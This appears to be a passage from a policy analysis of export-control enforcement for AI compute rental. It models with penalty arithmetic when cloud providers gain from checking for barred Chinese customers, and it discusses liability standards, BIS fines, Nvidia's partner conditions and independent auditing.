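Suppose a provider earns a margin *m* on each customer over the life of the contract, and a check costs *c*. A share *p* of customers is barred, and the check finds a share *s* of those. If the provider serves a barred customer, the authorities catch the provider with probability *d* and impose a penalty *F*. For now, the penalty is the same whether or not the provider ran a check.

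Without checks, the provider earns *m* − *pdF* per customer on average. With checks, it pays *c*, gives up the margin on the barred customers it finds, and still risks a penalty for the ones it misses. It then earns

*m* − *c* − *psm* − *p*(1 − *s*)*dF*.

Checking is more profitable when

*dF* > *m* + *c*/(*ps*).

The left side is the expected penalty for serving one barred customer. The right side consists of the margin the provider loses by turning that customer away and the cost of all the checks needed to find one.

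Suppose a provider earns a margin of $2 million on each customer, a check costs $20,000, 1% of customers are barred, and checks detect half of them. The provider then finds an average of one barred customer in every 200 checks, which cost $4 million, and loses another $2 million by turning that customer away. Checking therefore saves the provider money only if the expected penalty for serving a barred customer exceeds $6 million. If the authorities catch one violation in 20, the penalty itself has to exceed $120 million.

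The hypothetical Singapore company's contract is worth $35 million. The maximum US civil penalty for a large violation is twice the transaction's value, or $70 million if BIS counts the rental contract as the transaction. On these figures, the provider would lose money by checking unless the chance of punishment rose from 5% to about 8.6%.

All these inputs are assumptions, and some of them matter much more than others. The table changes one at a time.

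| Change to the assumptions | Expected penalty needed | Penalty needed if *d* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | $120 million |
| The check costs $5,000 | $3 million | $60 million |
| 5% of customers are barred | $2.8 million | $56 million |
| 0.1% of customers are barred | $42 million | $840 million |
| The check finds only 10% of barred customers | $22 million | $440 million |
| An equally profitable customer is waiting (*m* = 0) | $4 million | $80 million |
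| The chips would stand idle (*m* = $30 million) | $34 million | $680 million |

The last two rows differ because *m* is what the provider loses by refusing the customer. A provider with a waiting list loses almost nothing, but one that can't find another customer loses nearly the whole contract, because it still has to pay for its chips and building and saves little except electricity.

Even a free check wouldn't pay if the expected penalty were smaller than *m*. The provider would do better not to know.

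Providers have more reason to check large contracts, because the maximum penalty grows with the contract while the cost of a check grows much more slowly. If the margin stays at the same share of the price, a 3.4% chance of punishment is enough to justify a $20,000 check on a $350 million contract, while a $3.5 million contract requires a 60% chance. The model supports Egan and Heim's proposal to concentrate checks on the biggest customers.

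### How the legal standard changes the sum

The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which a provider that serves a barred customer is liable regardless of what it knew or did. Other standards excuse some providers, and the table compares the standards using the original figures.

| Legal standard | Which provider escapes | Penalty needed if *d* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | None that served a barred customer | $120 million |
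| Defence for an adequate check | One that ran the check and found nothing | $60 million |
| Safe harbour for a signed statement | One that holds the statement and knows of no problem | No penalty is large enough |
| Knowledge only | One that doesn't know | No penalty is large enough |

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a business will not be punished if it takes certain steps. If a customer's signature is enough to qualify, a provider that goes further spends $20,000 on the check and loses an average of $10,000 in margin on barred customers, for nothing in return. The clause that lets US banks rely on a customer's certificate has this weakness, though banks must also monitor the account.

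A pure knowledge standard has the same effect and can be worse. If a provider's check turns up something ambiguous, such as a holding company with a Hong Kong address, BIS could use that record against the provider. A competitor that never checked has no such record. A ban on wilful avoidance helps only where BIS can show that the competitor already suspected something.

Although it is more lenient, a rule with a defence for adequate checks needs only half the penalty that strict liability does to give a provider reason to check. Under strict liability, a provider that checks is still liable for the barred customers it misses. The defence removes that liability, so checking is worth more. The condition becomes *dF* > *sm* + *c*/*p*, or $3 million.

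But providers would then buy the cheapest check that qualifies. If a $100 search of government lists were enough, an expected penalty of little more than $10,000 would lead every provider to run one, and the searches would find almost nobody. Strict liability gives a provider a reason to find as many barred customers as it can. A regulator that offers the defence has to specify a good check itself, such as a shareholder record from an independent source and a written answer about who appoints the board.

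Under the November 2026 rule, the compute provider faces something close to the knowledge standard after a change of ownership. By contrast, the presumption in Note 3 gives the chip seller a reason to verify, since the seller can't claim ignorance if the data centre won't answer.

The suspended Affiliates Rule is stricter for subsidiaries of listed companies. BIS warned exporters that it could hold them strictly liable for illegal transactions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS warns industry about added compliance obligations for new 50% rule* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025) explains that what the exporter knew would affect only the size of the penalty. If an exporter knows of a listed owner, can't establish the size of its stake and goes ahead without a licence, BIS may treat that decision as evidence of knowledge. An exporter that knows of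 a listed owner therefore has a reason to find out how large the stake is.

### What US authorities charge

In January 2025 the maximum civil penalty was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, according to BIS's *Penalties* page. Criminal penalties can reach $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars anyone from taking part with it in export transactions covered by US rules.

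BIS sometimes imposes the full amount. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252.5 million for shipping about $126 million worth of machines to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC through South Korea. The settlement also requires two internal compliance audits and denies the company export privileges for three years, but BIS suspended the denial as long as the company pays and completes the audits (Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*). BIS appears to have imposed only one larger penalty on its own, the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in April 2023, a case Carlson and Huneke describe.

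Companies that come forward pay much less. Exyte, a German engineering firm, reported its own violations and paid $1.5 million, when the maximum was more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for four years of unlicensed shipments of sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports that Bosch was the first company to avoid criminal prosecution under a new Justice Department policy that rewards cooperation.

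Even the discount may not persuade a provider to confess. Exyte's penalty was about 53% of the value of the goods. If strict liability applied and the Japanese provider discovered in month 12 that it had been serving a restricted company, confessing would bring a penalty of about $18 million on the whole contract at Exyte's rate. If it quietly dropped the customer instead, a 5% chance of a $70 million penalty would cost it $3.5 million on average. Confessing would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery was above 26%. Individual managers might be more willing to confess if they faced prison.

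None of these companies rented out computing power, and the cases mostly concerned shipments to companies on BIS's own lists. The cases show how large *F* can be, but they provide little evidence about *d*, the chance that anyone would notice a hidden parent company.

The agency's penalty totals are also a poor guide to how often BIS catches violators, which is what a provider deciding whether to check wants to know. Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Civil penalties made up $108 million of the 2025 total, and $95 million of that came from a single settlement with Cadence, a chip-design software firm.

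BIS completed 1,840 checks on exported goods and their buyers in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of them after shipment. David Peters, its head of enforcement, told Congress in February 2026 that its resources were "spread thin" (The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*). In July his superior, Jeffrey Kessler, said investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. Kessler was supporting a request to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 staff (Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*).

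Penalties also arrive late. Applied Materials committed its last violation in July 2022 and settled more than three and a half years later. If a provider discounts future costs at 10% a year, a penalty four years away counts for about 68% of its face value. The $120 million in the first calculation would have to rise to about $176 million to offset that delay.

Peters told Congress that the maximum fines were too low to deter bad actors. The US Senate's *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*, a bill from Senators Kennedy and Kim, would raise the maximum civil penalty to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. Congressman Keith Self had proposed the same increases in the House, according to his office's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025). On the $35 million contract, the new maximum would be $140 million, enough to make the $20,000 check worth its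 cost if the chance of punishment were 5%. Legislation to raise the fines was still pending in September 2026, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

### Competitors, resellers and lenders

The model leaves out competition between providers. In practice, some eligible customers will dislike the questions and go to a provider that asks fewer. If checks drove away 1% of eligible customers, the provider would lose about $20,000 in margin for each customer checked, as much as the check itself costs. The penalty needed would then rise from $120 million to about $200 million.

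Barred customers have even more reason to look for a provider that doesn't ask, and they may pay extra for it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that one source told CNBC of a proposal for Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese client. A larger upfront payment doesn't necessarily mean a higher total price, but if a barred customer paid 30% more for the $35 million contract, the provider's margin would grow by $10.5 million and the penalty needed would reach $330 million.

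Fines give a small reseller little reason to verify. A reseller with $5 million in assets can't pay more than that, however large the legal maximum. The model requires $6 million, so checking wouldn't pay even if the authorities caught every violation. The provider that supplies the reseller may still be liable, because *50 U.S.C. § 4819* makes it unlawful to cause or aid a violation as well as to commit one. A provider that knew it could be liable for its resellers' violations would have a reason to choose them carefully.

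Other possible losses also give a provider reason to check. A denial order would stop it from buying new US chips, and BIS can issue a temporary one for up to 180 days without hearing from the company first. If losing its next chip order would cost the provider $50 million in profit, its total loss would rise from $70 million to $120 million. This threat may worry a Japanese provider more than a fine would, since BIS could struggle to collect money from a company with no US assets.

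Lenders can apply pressure too. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, planned to rent advanced computing power to ByteDance. After the November rule, bankers who had agreed to finance the project stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, according to a Financial Times story that CNA republished as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. These lenders apparently knew who the customer was, but a lender that feared a customer had a hidden Chinese parent would have to ask the provider for evidence, and could make it a condition of the loan.

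### What Nvidia has asked of its partners

Nvidia can cut off a provider's chip supply without going to court, and in 2026 it began using that power to limit its partners' Chinese business. This comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, Bloomberg and CNBC, so the exact terms are uncertain.

The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients. According to Yeni Safak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, five people told the Financial Times that the condition applied only to future contracts, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* reports that sales staff and regional managers passed on the condition verbally during the summer, and that Nvidia more than halved the number of Asian companies allowed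 to buy its AI chips.

TechRadar describes the 51% as a share of revenue, while CNBC describes it as a share of chips. A provider that rented 49% of its chips to Chinese clients at a 30% higher price would pass a test based on chips but get more than 55% of its revenue from those clients.

The condition was also much looser than the November rule that followed. If Datasection rented 49% of its 5,080 B300s to Chinese companies, it would supply them with about 134 million TPP, which is 11 times the threshold above which the rule can require a licence.

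After BIS announced the rule, companies that sell Nvidia chips went further. They told neoclouds (specialised AI computing providers) to stop serving Chinese firms altogether if they wanted more chips, according to a CNBC report cited in Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. Three people told the Financial Times that Nvidia then had Dell, Supermicro and other server makers stop shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

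A halt like this can hurt a provider far more than a fine, but it gives the provider little reason to check its customers, because a Malaysian data centre with excellent records loses its servers just as one with no records does. To reward checking, Nvidia would have to resume shipments first to the providers with the best evidence.

The 51% condition could even discourage checking. A provider close to the limit needs as many customers as possible to count as non-Chinese. It can count 1,000 H100s as Singaporean if it accepts the invented company's signed statement, but it may fail Nvidia's test if it investigates and finds the new owner. A complete ban on Chinese customers creates the same temptation, and the provider has more to lose. Under either condition, someone other than the provider needs to do the counting.

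Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, doesn't do that counting. Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must now enrol in it to become official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). The software gathers information about chips, including their locations, so it could help Nvidia notice that a server had left Johor for Shenzhen. But a Shenzhen company can rent the same server without moving it.

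Nvidia's interests are mixed as well. It booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, according to company accounts cited by the Financial Times, though some of that came from Taiwan and China. It loses a buyer whenever it cuts off a provider. But it also has to consider its legal risks and its standing in Washington. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, it has warned customers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action, and it has set up an oversight committee for export compliance.

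### When do gatekeepers work?

In *Gatekeepers: The Anatomy of a Third-Party Enforcement Strategy* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman uses "gatekeeper" to mean a private party that can prevent someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For example, an accountant can refuse to approve false accounts, and a compute provider can refuse to rent out chips.

Kraakman argued that making gatekeepers liable is worthwhile under four conditions. Direct penalties must fail to deter the wrongdoers, and gatekeepers must have too little reason of their own to stop them. Gatekeepers must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even though wrongdoers will look for alternatives. And the law must be able to make gatekeepers detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

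Compute rental meets the first condition fairly well, since a company in Shenzhen has little to fear from a US court. Judging by the calculations above, it often meets the second too. Providers can afford to detect misconduct by large customers, but not by small ones. The most doubtful condition is that gatekeepers can reliably stop the misconduct, because a refused customer needs to find only one careless provider, as with the company-formation agents. Liability would therefore have to cover nearly every company that can supply 1,000 H100s.

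High penalties can also make firms too cautious. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this for banks in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). Banks report suspicious transactions to the government, which uses the reports to decide what to investigate. If the fine for missing a criminal is very high, a bank protects itself by reporting weak suspicions as well as strong ones. The government gets more reports but learns less from them, because it can no longer tell which ones the bank took seriously. Takáts proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

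The earlier example of 1,000 customers, ten of them secretly training models, shows how this could happen with compute. If the provider reported only the 40 customers its software flagged, an agency able to investigate 40 cases would find all ten. If the provider reported all 1,000 without ranking them, the agency would have to pick 40 at random and would find, on average, 0.4 customers secretly training models.

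Compute providers are perhaps more likely to refuse customers than to report them. A provider gains by refusing a customer whose chance of being barred is greater than *m*/(*dF*). With a $2 million margin (*m*) and a 5% chance (*d*) of a $70 million penalty (*F*), that threshold is 57%, so the provider refuses only very suspicious customers. With a 20% chance of a $140 million penalty, the threshold falls to 7%. The provider would then refuse ten companies that each had a one-in-ten chance of being barred, though on average nine of them would be eligible. A better check could avoid this, if it cost less than the business it saved.

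So a higher *F* helps most when providers can find out which customers are barred. When they can't, it mainly leads them to avoid any customer with a shareholder whose name sounds Chinese.

### Changing who pays the auditor

Regulators could instead raise *d* by having outside auditors read the providers' files. If an audit had a 50% chance of exposing a barred customer and leading to a penalty, the penalty needed in the first calculation would fall from $120 million to $12 million. But the auditor would need a reason to report what it found, and an auditor hired by the provider may worry that reporting a problem would lose it the next contract.

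Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Industrial plants there had to commission private audits of their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year trial with 473 plants, the researchers randomly assigned about half to a different system.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so auditors no longer depended on the plants for work. Other technicians revisited some of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

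Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

This is strong evidence that auditors respond to how they are chosen and paid. The new system combined several changes, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed. Plants probably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. An honest audit of customer files would do less if BIS had no staff to read it.

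### What an audit of customer checks would involve

Under a similar scheme for compute, providers above a certain size would pay into a fund, and a regulator or industry body would assign each one an auditor at random. The auditor would carry out the file audit described earlier on every customer renting more than 750 H100s or the equivalent, and would also ask who appoints each customer's board. A second auditor would repeat some of the work.

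If the auditor had visited the Japanese provider in month 12, it would probably have found the Chinese buyer on the Singapore register. The provider would then have known about the sale and had to act. Under a knowledge standard, the provider might not be liable for the previous four months, so the audit would protect the remaining chip-hours but give the provider little reason to have checked earlier.

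BIS can't simply send auditors into a data centre in Osaka, but it could make an audit a condition of a licence, or accept a good audit report as part of the evidence that chip sellers must obtain under Note 3. It should be wary of letting the seller choose the auditor, since the seller also wants the order to go ahead. The audits in the Applied Materials settlement are internal, so they are a weak model for this.

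Ownership is harder to audit than chimney emissions, which a technician in Gujarat could measure again. Repeating an audit of customer files would catch an auditor who skipped the work, but not one fooled by a nominee shareholder, because the second auditor would read the same register. A regulator could measure providers' checks better by sending them test applications from companies whose hidden owners it already knew and counting how many they accepted.

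Cost is a weak objection to auditing for large providers. One with 22 customers, each renting 1,000 H100s, takes in about $385 million a year at the price assumed earlier. Auditing each customer's file at $10,000 would cost it $220,000, or less than 0.06% of revenue. For a provider with only 200 H100s, an audit with a minimum price of $100,000 would cost nearly 3% of revenue. Such a provider can't reach the threshold in the November 2026 rule by itself, so a regulator could exempt it unless its data centre was linked to others.

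Market concentration is a more serious concern. Large cloud providers already have compliance departments, and every fixed cost gives them an advantage over smaller rivals, which could leave customers with fewer places to rent compute. There may also be few auditors. If only three firms could trace ownership through Singapore, Hong Kong and the British Virgin Islands, each would repeatedly audit the same providers and might sell them other services between audits. Assigning auditors at random would then do less to make them independent, and the regulator would have to forbid those other contracts or train more firms.
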